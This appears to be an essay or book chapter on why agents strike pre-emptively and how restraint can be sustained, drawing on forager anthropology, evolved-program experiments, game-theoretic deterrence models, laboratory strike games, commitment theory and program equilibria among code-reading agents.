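Several anthropologists think the spread of the power to kill once made human societies more equal and more restrained. Among chimpanzees, a strong male can often dominate a group by force. Christopher Boehm's *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) argued that human foragers reversed this, with ordinary members acting together to keep would-be bullies down, first through ridicule and disobedience, then expulsion, and in extreme cases killing. Weapons made this easier because, as Hobbes had observed, a strong man who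 is asleep or off guard is no safer than anyone else.

In *Human Uniqueness* (1999), Paul Bingham stressed the ability to kill from a distance, which makes joining a coalition much less risky. Suppose *n* people attack one. If only one attacker can get close enough to fight at a time, the target does as much harm in total as in a duel, so each attacker faces 1/*n* of the risk of a duel. If all of them can throw spears at once, the fight is also over *n* times sooner, and each attacker's risk falls to 1/*n*² of a duel's. With ten attackers, that is a hundredth instead of a tenth.

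Herbert Gintis, Carel van Schaik and Boehm combined these ideas in *Zoon Politikon* (2015). They argued that once anyone could kill a leader, leaders had to persuade, and selection favoured people who were good at forming coalitions and living by their rules. Richard Wrangham, in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), argued that language mattered more than weapons. Chimpanzees kill without weapons when several catch one alone, but people can also agree beforehand on whom to kill and trust one another to take part. He thinks many generations of such executions removed the most hot-tempered men and made the species tamer.

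Much of the evidence comes from recent foragers. The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded a case among the !Kung of southern Africa of a community that jointly killed a man who had murdered several people. Wooden spears from Schöningen in Germany show that people had hunting weapons at least 200,000 years ago. Wrangham also cites the smaller faces and lighter build of modern humans, changes that resemble the differences between dogs and wolves.

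None of this shows how often early humans executed bullies, or that doing so changed human nature. Changes in diet or climate could also have altered the skeleton. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that recent mobile foragers are a poor guide to the distant past, when some people probably lived in large, settled and unequal societies. Weapons also did not keep everyone equal later on. Gintis and his colleagues themselves hold that dominance returned once rulers could accumulate wealth and use it to pay armed followers.

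Even if the argument is right, it concerns a killer who could not kill the whole group. The coalition could risk attacking him because most of its members would survive and his death would end the threat. If he could have destroyed everyone on learning of the plot, trying to kill him might have caused the disaster the coalition wanted to prevent. The early human case therefore supports spreading the power to kill individuals, as long as the rest can act against a killer, but not spreading the power to kill everybody.

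### Programs that starve by stealing

Selection can also act on software. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) let restraint and reproduction evolve together, starting from 16,384 short programs made of random bytes. In each round, every program receives 24 units of energy and shares a memory with a partner. Each instruction uses one unit, and the program with more energy is more likely to carry out the next instruction. There is no command for reproduction, so a program reproduces only if its code happens to copy itself over its partner's.

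One instruction steals energy from the partner. If it drains 16 units, the thief gains 12.8 and the rest is lost. Copying takes as few as 11 instructions, so two programs that copy without stealing can each end a round with 13 units to spare. If a program steals from one that doesn't, it nets 25.8 units and its partner loses 3. If both steal, each nets 9.8. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which the replicator equation predicts that theft will take over.

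Programs that could copy themselves appeared, and stealing remained rare even though partners met at random and could not remember each other. Jha and colleagues explain that programs that steal waste energy that both they and their partners need, so they run more slowly and may fail to finish copying themselves. In a test without mutation, these programs became significantly rarer when the amount per theft rose from 16 to 32 units.

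A further test with an easier stealing instruction shows that starvation is only part of the explanation. If it were the full explanation, the thieves that took the most per theft should have done worst. But thieves made up 31 per cent of the population when each theft took 16 units, about 8 per cent at 24 units and 30 per cent at 64. Changing the fraction of energy lost in each theft made little difference.

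The timing of reproduction seems to matter too. In a simpler model, energy determined which of two agents reproduced. When the researchers measured energy after the two had interacted, defectors took over because their gains immediately helped them reproduce. When they measured it before the interaction, cooperators took over in the same environment. When the timing could also evolve, cooperators won if mutual defection reduced total energy or left it unchanged, and kept a substantial share of the population if mutual defection increased it.

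"Cooperation" has a narrow meaning in this work. Jha and colleagues point out that programs that never steal still reproduce by overwriting others. In the terms used here, overwriting is a strike, since it destroys the other program's code. Selection in these experiments worked against wasting energy, but destroying other agents remained the ordinary way to reproduce.

Designed agents differ further because developers and buyers decide which ones to copy and also supply their electricity. A trading program that ruins its counterparties still has power as long as its owner keeps paying for it, so starvation would restrain the program only if the owner's income depended on the ruined firms. The result about timing carries over more easily. A buyer who renews whichever program made the most money last quarter is counting gains after the interaction, which is the order in which defectors won.

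Designers can copy agents, and this can favour restraint because agents may often meet copies of themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, suppose a fraction *a* of each agent's meetings are with its own type and the rest are random. Restraint then does better than striking when *a* is above one third, because strikers too often meet other strikers. But a program could learn to recognise its copies, hold back with them and strike everyone else.

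The people who select designed agents can also look ahead, which natural selection cannot do. A developer can withdraw a program because of what it did in a test, before it has harmed anyone. Whether developers will do so depends on how they compete with each other. If a dangerous program sells better and the harm would fall on all developers equally, a careful developer loses customers to a careless one. Requiring every developer to run the same tests before selling a program removes that disadvantage, provided the tests can detect the danger.

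## Remove the reasons to strike first

The distrust that Hobbes called diffidence can reinforce itself. In "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack", an essay in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. The householder can work this out, which gives him a reason to shoot before the burglar does. The burglar can work that out too, and so on.

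A small chance of being shot can be enough to start this reasoning. Suppose (with invented figures) that 10 per cent of people in this position would shoot whatever they expected. Another 15 per cent would shoot if they put the chance of being shot at 10 per cent or more, another 20 per cent if they put it at 25 per cent, another 25 per cent at 45 per cent, and the remaining 30 per cent at 70 per cent. If everyone knows these figures, the first group gives the second a reason to shoot. That raises the danger to 25 per cent, which is enough for the third group, and so on until everyone shoots. If the second group had needed a danger of 12 per cent, only the first group would have shot. Slightly reassuring the most nervous agents can therefore prevent a great deal of violence.

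### When both sides nearly know the facts

Fear can also destroy a peace that both sides prefer and understand almost perfectly, as Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, showed with a model of two armed groups. In each round, both groups choose whether to stay peaceful or attack, and the first attack ends the peace for good. Four payoffs matter, each of which includes everything that happens afterwards:

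- Π, from lasting peace
- *F*, from attacking a peaceful rival
- *W*, from attacking when the rival attacks at the same moment
- *S*, from being attacked while peaceful

*F* is greater than *W*, which is greater than *S*. Under complete information, each group knows all the payoffs and knows that the other knows them. Peace is then an equilibrium whenever Π is at least as large as *F*.

Now suppose that the value of peace varies slightly between rounds, and that each group has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of it. A group with a low enough estimate attacks no matter what it expects its rival to do. A group with a slightly higher estimate attacks too, because its rival's estimate may be low enough to make the rival attack. The same reasoning then applies to a group with a still higher estimate, so the cut-off for attacking keeps rising. It stops where a group would stay peaceful even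 if it thought its rival was as likely to attack as not, because a group at the cut-off thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be above or below its own.

At those odds, peace yields (Π + *S*)/2 on average and attacking yields (*F* + *W*)/2. So peace lasts only if

Π > *F* + (*W* − *S*)

The term in brackets is the gain from pre-emption, which is what a group saves by attacking when its rival attacks. It corresponds to what Clifton called fear. The condition stays the same as the errors in the estimates shrink towards zero, so better intelligence about the value of peace does not remove it. The stag hunt used earlier, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, lies exactly on the boundary.

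### Whether more weapons help

Equal increases in both sides' weapons make war more destructive, which lowers *F*, so they always support peace under complete information, but they can undermine peace under strategic risk. The payoffs in this table are invented, and peace is worth 10.

| Weapons on both sides | *F* | *W* | *S* | Peace must be worth, with complete information | Peace must be worth, with strategic risk |
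|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 8 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Intermediate | 7 | 3 | −2 | 7 | 12 |
| Extremely destructive | −7 | −8 | −9 | −7 | −6 |

Intermediate weapons make an unprovoked attack slightly less attractive, but they make being caught by surprise much worse, so the gain from pre-emption rises from 1 to 5 and peace fails. With extremely destructive weapons, who attacks first matters little, so the motives for unprovoked attack and for pre-emption are both weak.

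Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that this could explain why nuclear weapons seem to have helped prevent open war between the Cold War powers, while semi-automatic rifles have fuelled civil wars in Africa. The two cases differ in many other ways, so they illustrate the model but don't test it. The result for extreme weapons also assumes that an attacker suffers nearly as much as its victim, which would not hold if a surprise attack could destroy the victim's arsenal, however large. Two agents that arm from the first row to the third, or disarm from the third to the first, have to pass through the second.

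Unequal strength also has a mixed effect. Under complete information, it always makes peace harder, because the stronger side gains more from attacking. Under strategic risk, it can make peace easier. Peace then requires the product of the two sides' values of Π − *F* to exceed the product of their values of *W* − *S*. For two groups with intermediate weapons, the products are 3 × 3 = 9 and 5 × 5 = 25, so peace fails. If one group is instead far stronger, it gets 8.5 from attacking first, and being surprised lowers its payoff by only 0.5 because it wins anyway. The weaker group gets 1 from attacking first, and being surprised lowers its payoff by 0.5 because it loses anyway. The products are then 1.5 × 9 = 13.5 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so peace holds. But if the stronger group's payoff from attacking first rose above 10, its payoff from peace, it would attack even if it expected the other side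 to stay peaceful. The weaker group must therefore keep enough weapons to make conquering it unprofitable.

### Shields, allies and peacekeepers

A missile shield may also make its owner less afraid of a surprise attack, a benefit the earlier calculation left out. Chassang and Padró i Miquel weighed this benefit against the weaker threat of retaliation and found that the shield usually does more harm than good if agents are patient.

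Suppose that an agent loses 2 more if it is surprised than if it fights from the start, and that a shield reduces its owner's loss by 1 in every later round of fighting. The shield can offset the disadvantage of being surprised only once, so it lowers the value that peace must have by at most 2. But it also raises the owner's payoff from attacking by δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. That increase is 1 if δ is 0.5 and 9 if δ is 0.9. Once δ exceeds two thirds, the increase is greater than 2, so the shield makes peace harder to keep.

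A defensive alliance avoids this problem if the ally helps a member only when that member is attacked first. The promise makes a surprise attack less damaging to the member and less attractive to its enemy, but doesn't protect the member if it starts the war. The ally has to be able to tell who attacked first, because otherwise its help protects the member no matter who started the war.

If outside peacekeepers arrive late, an attacker keeps the gains of its surprise and escapes part of the punishment, so under complete information the promise of late intervention undermines peace. Under strategic risk the promise can help, because a group that expects rescue has less to lose by waiting. Chassang and Padró i Miquel found that intervention is most useful when the victim of the first attack falls further and further behind. If the victim can recover and hit back, late intervention mostly protects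 the aggressor.

### When attacking is easier than defending

The ease of attack affects arms spending as well as the risk of war. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The simplest version of the model can produce four situations.

| | An unprovoked attack pays | An unprovoked attack does not pay |
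|---|---|---|
| **Attackers have the advantage** | Both attack | Stag hunt: both hold back or both attack |
| **Defenders have the advantage** | Chicken: one attacks, the other defends | Both hold back |

Bressler and colleagues argue that states' welfare first falls and then rises as attack becomes easier, whereas most writers on the subject have held that it only falls. States do best when defence is much easier than attack, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. As attack becomes easier, they must spend more to keep the peace, and eventually deterrence fails and they fight. If attack becomes easier still, wars get shorter, and states spend less on arms because moving first matters more than having a bigger army. States are worst off in between, where peace is expensive and wars are long.

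Japan's period of warring states, from about 1467 to 1600, fits this pattern. For over a century no warlord could conquer and hold much territory. Better organisation and new weapons then let three leaders unify the country, and more than 250 years of peace followed.

The right-hand side of the U offers little reassurance for agents that can destroy each other. In the model, a quick war improves average welfare because the winner takes over the loser's resources and no longer has to arm, while the loser gets nothing from then on. Arrangements for coexistence are meant to prevent that outcome. Bressler and colleagues also urge caution because leaders have often overestimated the advantage of attacking. Germany in 1941 and Iraq in 1980 both expected quick victories but ended up fighting for years.

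In their model, the ease of attack stops mattering if war costs so much that even certain victory is worse than peace, because then no state attacks. Suppose two states each have resources of 1 a year and split disputed benefits worth 0.4 equally. Each would value the other's territory at 0.5 and spends 0.2 on arms, and δ is 0.9. Victory then brings the other half of the disputed benefits, worth 0.2, plus 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.63 from gaining the territory and no longer spending on arms. War must therefore cost the winner more than 0.83 a year to deter attack completely. Part of that figure is the saving on arms, so an expensive arms race gives each side another reason to end the rivalry by force.

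### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

So far each agent has seen what its rival does. Real agents can be wrong about a rival in several ways, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, separate:

- Mistrust is uncertainty about what a rival wants or is able to do.
- Misperception is a mistaken reading of something the rival did.
- Misunderstanding is uncertainty about how the rival has read one's own actions, or about how much it trusts one now.

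In the basic model, each agent is either normal, with the preferences of a stag hunt, or bad, and always takes the hostile action. If both move at once, peace is possible only if neither puts the chance that the other is bad above a certain limit. With the stag hunt payoffs used earlier, the limit is 50 per cent. Trust on one side isn't enough. If A is known to be normal but thinks B is probably bad, A takes the hostile action, and B, expecting this, does the same.

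Peace can be easier to reach when agents take turns. The first mover can make a peaceful gesture, which a normal rival will return. With the same payoffs and no misperception, it will do so as long as it puts the chance that its rival is bad at no more than 67 per cent. That limit falls as peaceful gestures become more likely to look hostile, and reaches 50 per cent if a third of them do. This result assumes that the second agent can answer a hostile move on equal terms, which might be true of a troop build-up but not of a strike that disarms the victim.

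Misunderstanding matters when agents keep dealing with each other. Suppose two normal agents, A and B, each start out 90 per cent sure that the other is normal rather than bad, and peaceful acts look hostile 2 per cent of the time. A makes a peaceful move that B misreads. B now thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that A is bad, and responds with hostility. A doesn't know about the error and sees no cause for the hostility, so it puts the chance that B is bad at 74 per cent. Neither agent will risk another peaceful move if it thinks the chance that the other is bad is above 66 per cent, so they stay in conflict for ever.

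If A could see how B had read its move, it would recognise B's hostile response as an honest mistake. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that normal agents who can see how their moves were read eventually settle into peace. Better sensors reduce misperception, but to clear up misunderstanding, each side needs to tell the other how it has interpreted recent events. A hotline can serve this purpose if each side believes what it hears.

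Making errors rarer helps less than one would expect. In a version where agents remember only the latest move, an error starts a conflict, and the agents then try peace again at regular intervals. With the figures above, they try every third round if 2 per cent of peaceful acts look hostile, every sixth if 1 per cent do, and only every 58th if 0.1 per cent do. They wait longer because an apparently hostile act looks more like proof of bad intentions when errors are rare. However rare errors become, the agents spend a substantial part of their time in conflict. But these agents care only about the current round, and more patient ones might take more risks to restore trust.

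### People who strike for no gain

Laboratory experiments can show whether people strike out of fear when they have nothing to gain. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) let pairs of players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, either player could "deactivate" the other. The attacker earned no money from this, but the other player lost all past earnings and most future ones, and could no longer strike back.

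Abbink and de Haan ran four treatments to separate spite, fear of the other player's spite, and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust reduced hostility considerably. According to a later paper by Abbink, fear led up to 80 per cent of subjects to strike.

The psychologist Dora Simunovic developed a shorter game with a similar result. In a version described in *Vasopressin enhances human preemptive strike in both males and females*, two players each hold 3,000 yen and have 15 seconds to decide whether to press a red button. If neither presses, both keep their money. The first to press loses 700 yen, and the other player loses more and can no longer press. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) found that a significant share of people pressed the button, although nobody could profit by pressing.

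Group loyalty had little effect on whether players attacked. Simunovic and colleagues divided players into arbitrary groups and found that they attacked members of their own group about as often as outsiders. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017), a follow-up with 176 participants, confirmed that fear, not spite, led people to attack members of other groups.

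*War or Peace?*, a study of American, Chinese and Japanese participants, added a blue button as a defensive alternative. In every country, most of those who had chosen red switched to blue. National rivalry had some effect, as Chinese and Japanese players were more likely to stay with red against each other than against Americans. But only 15 per cent of Chinese participants stayed with red against Japanese opponents, and 24 per cent of Japanese participants did so against Chinese opponents. People who attack out of fear will often accept protection instead, but that protection must not also shield them from the consequences of attacking.

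### Rockets, balance and trade

*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports the experiment that comes closest to an arms race. It paired 228 students for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars and could buy one "rocket" for $1. A strike cost $1.50. A player who struck with more rockets ruined the other, who lost all past earnings and 90 per cent of future ones. A strike with equal numbers ruined both players, and a strike with fewer ruined only the striker.

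Game theory predicts no strikes and no rockets. The players know which round is the last, and a strike in that round costs money and gains the striker nothing. Reasoning backwards from there rules out strikes and rockets in every earlier round too.

| Treatment | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|
| Both start with none, arsenals visible | 13 of 29 | $7.22 |
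| Both start with none, arsenals hidden | 3 of 29 | $7.60 |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, arsenals visible | 21 of 30 | $2.43 |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, arsenals visible, with trade | 7 of 26 | $3.27 |

Most buyers in the first two treatments said they wanted protection, and fewer than 5 per cent said they wanted to strike. But fear may not have been the only motive for striking. A player who expected to match a rival's purchases for ten more rounds could save $8.50 by striking once. Victory similarly frees states from an arms race in the model by Bressler and colleagues. Three players struck in the last round, when they had nothing left to protect, which looks more like spite.

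Players struck far less often when their arsenals were balanced. When arsenals were visible and both players started equal, players struck only when they were ahead. One player got ahead in 17 pairs, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them at the first opportunity. In the other 12 pairs, both players bought a rocket every round and neither ever struck. When one player began half a rocket ahead, balance was impossible and 70 per cent of pairs ended in a strike. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, also found that attacks were most frequent in an unequal contest, where three people faced one.

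The theoretical claim that inequality can support peace concerns large gaps, so these findings don't necessarily contradict it. Of the nine unequal pairs that stayed peaceful without trade, seven kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets, whereas 15 of the 21 strikes happened at a gap of half a rocket. Part of this pattern is automatic, because nine players struck in the first round, when the gap could only be half a rocket. Still, a player whose narrow lead may soon disappear has a reason to strike quickly. A designer should aim for equality that neither side can easily upset, and be most careful when one side has just moved slightly ahead.

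In each round of the trade treatment, the two players bargained over how to split $7. If they agreed, they received their shares instead of their ordinary earnings; otherwise they got their ordinary earnings. A strike ended the bargaining for good. Players nearly always agreed, usually on an equal split. Trade reduced strikes from 70 to 27 per cent of pairs but did not reduce spending on rockets, so players still insured themselves against attack. The researchers added trade only to the unequal treatment, where strikes were most common. An attacker also could not seize the gains from trade, whereas outside the experiment it might seize a partner's factories.

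### Should agents hide their weapons?

Hiding the arsenals cut the share of pairs in which a player struck from 45 to 10 per cent, which counts against the view that openness makes agents safer. In 16 of the pairs with hidden arsenals, one player was ahead at some point, but none of those players struck. They didn't know they were ahead, and striking an equal or stronger rival would have ruined them.

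The finding is consistent with the strategic-risk model because the two concern different kinds of uncertainty. An agent is more likely to strike when it is unsure whether a rival will attack, but less likely to when it is unsure whether its own strike would succeed. Hiding the arsenals made players less sure that a strike would succeed, and a failed strike was fatal in this game, so nervous players waited.

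That result does not justify secrecy about everything. Players knew that no rival could have bought more than one rocket a round, whereas real agents may suspect a secret breakthrough. Players also spent about as much on rockets when arsenals were hidden as when they were visible. And agents cannot agree to limit weapons that they can't inspect. Missile submarines suggest a reasonable compromise, because each side can know roughly how many the other has and what they can do without knowing where they are. A designer should hide whatever would help an attacker disarm its victim, and disclose the size of the force and the rules for using it.

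### When a rival is growing stronger

An agent starts a pre-emptive war because it expects to be attacked very soon, and a preventive war because its rival will be stronger later, even if the rival is harmless now. The political scientist Graham Allison studied 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one and found that 12 ended in war, though the result depends on which cases one counts.

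*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested the logic with a bargaining game in which only the declining player could start a war, so fear of attack played no part. In each of two stages, the rising player offered the declining player a share of 10 tokens. The declining player could accept or fight for all 20. Fighting cost each side 5 tokens and cancelled any earlier offer. The declining player's chance of winning fell from 80 per cent in the first stage to 30 per cent in the second.

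Fighting at once was worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average to the other player. The rising player could offer at most 10 in the first stage and had no reason to keep a promise about the second. So theory predicts war, even though fighting wastes 10 tokens that the players could have shared. If the chance of winning in the first stage is 70 per cent rather than 80, fighting is worth only 9 tokens, and an offer of 9 should keep the peace. A binding promise about the second stage should also keep the peace, because the rising player can then offer 11 in total.

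| Treatment | Theory predicts | Games with war in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning at first | War | 56.6% |
| 70% chance of winning at first | Peace | 41.0% |
| 80% chance, binding promise | Peace | 44.3% |

The differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but much smaller. Many players accepted when they should have fought, perhaps because they preferred a certain 10 tokens to a gamble worth 11. Others fought when peace was possible. Binding promises help only if the rising player promises enough, and in 42 per cent of the games that allowed them, the offer was below 11. About 60 per cent of those low offers led to war, as did 32 per cent of the sufficient ones.

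Abbink and colleagues also found fewer wars when players could exchange messages for two minutes before each game, and when the same two people played together throughout. When fighting cost 9 tokens instead of 5, wars almost disappeared, as long as the rising player offered as much as possible in the first stage.

The experiment supports slowing changes in power only indirectly, because it varied how strong the declining player was at the start, not how fast it declined. The argument for gradual change comes from theory. Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 every year, δ is 0.9, and a war costs each side 1 and gives the winner all future prizes, worth 10 in total. A state with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 7 from fighting now. If its chance will fall to 30 per cent next year, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.8, so it fights. If its chance will fall only to 77 per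 cent, waiting can be worth 1 + 0.9 × 6.7, or about 7.03, so the rising state can prevent war by conceding enough of this year's prize. It could keep doing so each year if the fall from 80 to 30 per cent were spread over 17 years. Sharing a new technology early, or introducing it in stages, would slow the shift.

### Small stakes and student players

Participants in the rocket experiment earned about $31.50 on average, and the worst they could do to each other was take most of it away. Larger stakes might make people more careful, but they would also give them more to fear. The students decided alone, without advisers, and could not talk to their partners. Each treatment had only 29 pairs, so the true rate of strikes could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 64 per cent with visible arsenals, and from 2 to 27 per cent with hidden ones. The experiments are better evidence about which changes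 reduce strikes than about how often governments or companies would strike.

Most of the strikes also left the attacker safe, whereas under mutual assured destruction the attacker would be ruined too. The closest case to mutual assured destruction was the 12 pairs who kept equal, visible arsenals through all 13 rounds. Players in those pairs knew that a strike would ruin both of them, and nobody pressed the button. In the hidden treatment, players could not be sure of this, and all three strikes ruined both sides. One happened in the first round, before anyone had a rocket. The player had read the instructions, heard them read aloud and taken a quiz on them, but said afterwards that the strike had been a mistake.

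## Make threats and promises believable

Mutual assured destruction rests on a threat that is hard to believe, since an agent that has lost everything gains nothing by retaliating. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates the problem with a simple game. B has a coin and can keep it or give it to A. A can then do nothing or start a nuclear war that ruins them both. A threatens war unless it gets the coin. If B keeps the coin anyway, A must choose between going without the coin and losing everything, so it will do nothing. B can foresee this, so it keeps the coin.

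A's threat can still be part of a Nash equilibrium. If B hands over the coin because it expects war otherwise, A never has to act, and neither agent gains by changing its plan alone. Game theorists exclude such cases by requiring subgame perfection, which means each agent's plan must be its best choice at every point the game could reach, including points the agents don't expect to reach. A's plan fails that requirement. So does a plan to retaliate after total destruction, if the survivors care at all about the people their weapons would kill.

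### Is it rational to intend retaliation?

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) argued that it can be right to intend a retaliation that would be wrong to carry out. He imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. Retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to end the human race. But the intention would very probably prevent the attack, and then there would be no retaliation. Kavka thought the nation should form the intention because so much was at stake.

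This contradicts a principle that Kavka traced in philosophers from Abelard to Sidgwick, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. He answered that most intentions matter only through the acts they lead to, but a deterrent intention also changes what other people do, even if nobody acts on it.

He then argued that a rational and good agent cannot form this intention. The agent knows it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. An agent that doesn't accept these reasons as conclusive for itself isn't good, and one that accepts them but is still disposed to retaliate isn't rational. The agent could vow to retaliate, but that would only be an attempt to form the intention.

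Kavka also devised a puzzle that isolates this difficulty. A donor will pay someone a million dollars for sincerely intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make them ill for a day. The money depends only on the intention, so by morning there seems to be no reason to drink. Someone who foresees this will find it hard to form the intention.

The philosopher David Gauthier thought a rational person would drink the toxin. In the 1980s he had defended deterrence similarly, by judging a plan as a whole instead of each act when the time comes. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, proposed a stricter test, under which carrying out a commitment is rational only if it leaves the agent better off than if it had never made one. Drinking the toxin passes because a day's illness and a million dollars are better than neither. Returning a neighbour's help with the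 harvest also passes, if the neighbour helped only because the agent sincerely assured them of help in return.

Threats normally fail the test. In Gauthier's example, two farmers share a lane, and one threatens to stop maintaining it unless the other keeps doing his part. If the other stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the first farmer without a usable lane. He would have done better to maintain it alone without making the threat. A rational agent could then make sincere promises but not sincere threats, and Gauthier admitted that his earlier defence of deterrence would be mistaken. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, had already sided with Kavka against that defence.

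The stricter test can also undermine promises that are worth making. Suppose an exchange of help has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 8 to an agent and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 0, while making no exchange is worth 5. Promising to return the help is worth making because it yields 6.4 on average. But in the unlucky case, keeping the promise leaves the agent worse off than if it had promised nothing, so under the test it should break the promise. A partner who foresees this may refuse to help. Gauthier considered a looser test, under which an agent keeps any commitment that was worth making at the time. That would justify keeping the promise, but it would also justify carrying out the threat to retaliate. Arms agreements involve this kind of luck, so anyone who wants states to keep them when they turn out badly has trouble explaining why the same reasoning doesn't support carrying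 out a failed threat.

The dispute probably won't reassure a government that has to guess what its enemy would do. A designer can avoid the dispute by setting up retaliation so that it doesn't require a new decision after the attack.

### Automatic retaliation

New British prime ministers write secret "letters of last resort" telling the commanders of nuclear submarines what to do if an attack destroys the government. This lets the prime minister decide how to respond before any attack, while the threat of retaliation can still prevent one, but it depends on the commanders obeying. Kahn's doomsday machine would retaliate automatically, without relying on commanders.

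Retaliation can deter without being certain. If an attacker would gain 1 without retaliation and lose 100 with it, any chance of retaliation above 1/101 (just under 1 per cent) is enough. The letters can therefore stay secret, because an enemy that sees even a small chance that they order retaliation has reason to hold back. With these numbers, making retaliation certain adds little deterrence, and a machine that retaliates on every warning will also act on false ones, with no officer like Petrov to doubt them. The case for automation is stronger if the attacker thinks it is about to be attacked itself. If escaping that attack were worth 50 to it, for example, the chance of retaliation would have to exceed one third.

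### Leaving something to chance

Many disputes between nuclear powers are over things that neither would deliberately destroy itself for. For these, Schelling described "the threat that leaves something to chance". An agent takes a step, such as sending troops into a disputed city, that could lead to nuclear war through accident or loss of control. Schelling compared this practice, known as brinkmanship, to rocking a boat that both parties are sitting in. It is more believable than a threat to start a suicidal war on purpose, because the agent has to accept only a small risk.

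If a challenger stands to gain 1 or lose 100, a 1 per cent risk of the loss is just enough to deter it. When the threat works, nobody runs that risk. But some challengers will misjudge the risk or want the prize more than expected, and each crisis they start is dangerous. Fifty such crises at 1 per cent each carry a 39 per cent chance of ruin. To keep the total below 5 per cent, the risk in each crisis would have to be about 0.1 per cent, which deters only challengers whose gain is less than about a thousandth of their possible loss.

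The defender faces the same risk as the challenger, so it may also give way. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) models this with a defender that holds something valuable and a challenger that may try to take it. The defender first chooses its conventional forces, which determine its chance *p* of winning a war. If the challenger acts, the defender either gives up what it holds or fights. A war ends in victory for one side or, by accident, in a nuclear exchange.

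Suppose the asset is worth *v* to each side, fighting costs each side *c* per unit of time, the hazard of a nuclear exchange is *n* per unit of time, and an exchange costs each side *N*. The nuclear danger then acts as an additional running cost of war, *nN*. With the model's remaining parameter, the speed at which conventional wars end, set to 1, two conditions must hold for deterrence:

The defender is willing to fight: *p* ≥ 1 − *v*/(*c* + *nN*)

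The challenger is unwilling to fight: *p* ≥ *v*/(*c* + *nN*)

The table uses invented figures, with *c* = 10.

| Value of the asset, *v* | Nuclear danger, *nN* | Defender will fight if *p* is at least | Challenger won't fight if *p* is at least | *p* needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

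When both sides value the asset highly, the hard part is deterring the challenger, and nuclear danger can replace some of the defender's troops. Schram suggests West Germany as an example. When both value it less, the hard part is keeping the defender willing to fight, and nuclear danger means the defender needs more troops. This may help explain why the United States did not use tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam, though there were other reasons.

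Wars become rarer in the model as the nuclear danger grows, partly because defenders give up more assets without a fight. Wars between evenly matched armies last longest, which leaves the most time for an accident. With these figures, a nuclear exchange is almost three times as likely in an even war as in one the defender has a 90 per cent chance of winning. An agent that expects to fight may therefore use overwhelming force to finish quickly. Schram reads the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 this way. About 30,000 troops entered the country and surrounded Budapest, and eight days later they had defeated the revolution.

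This complicates the advice to keep forces balanced. In the rocket experiment, balance prevented strikes, but in Schram's model it prolongs the wars that do start. The model covers only disputes in which neither side's survival is at stake, and only the defender can arm. Nuclear danger arises in the model only after fighting has begun, so it leaves out the Cuban missile crisis, where the danger arose without a conventional war.

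### Programs that read each other's code

States fight a nuclear war only once, as Conitzer and Oesterheld observe in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), so repeated dealings cannot make a promise about such a war believable. They describe another route to cooperation, which works in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each agent submits a computer program that can read the other program's code before choosing a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither agent would gain by switching programs alone.

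The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two agents that submit it get 3 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the agent that deviated gets at most 1. Neither agent has to trust the other, because each can see that the other's cooperation depends on its own.

But the programs must match exactly, so one extra space in either makes both defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a more robust program. With a probability of 1 per cent, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another. After about a hundred steps on average, one of the simulated programs cooperates without simulating further, and every program before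 it copies that move, so both agents cooperate.

An agent whose program always defects against this one gets 4 with a probability of 1 per cent and 1 otherwise, or 1.03 on average. Defecting occasionally is also worse than always cooperating. A program that defects a tenth of the time gains 0.1 from its own defections but loses about 0.3 because the other program copies them. The two programs needn't be identical, so independent developers could write their own versions. Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will cooperate.

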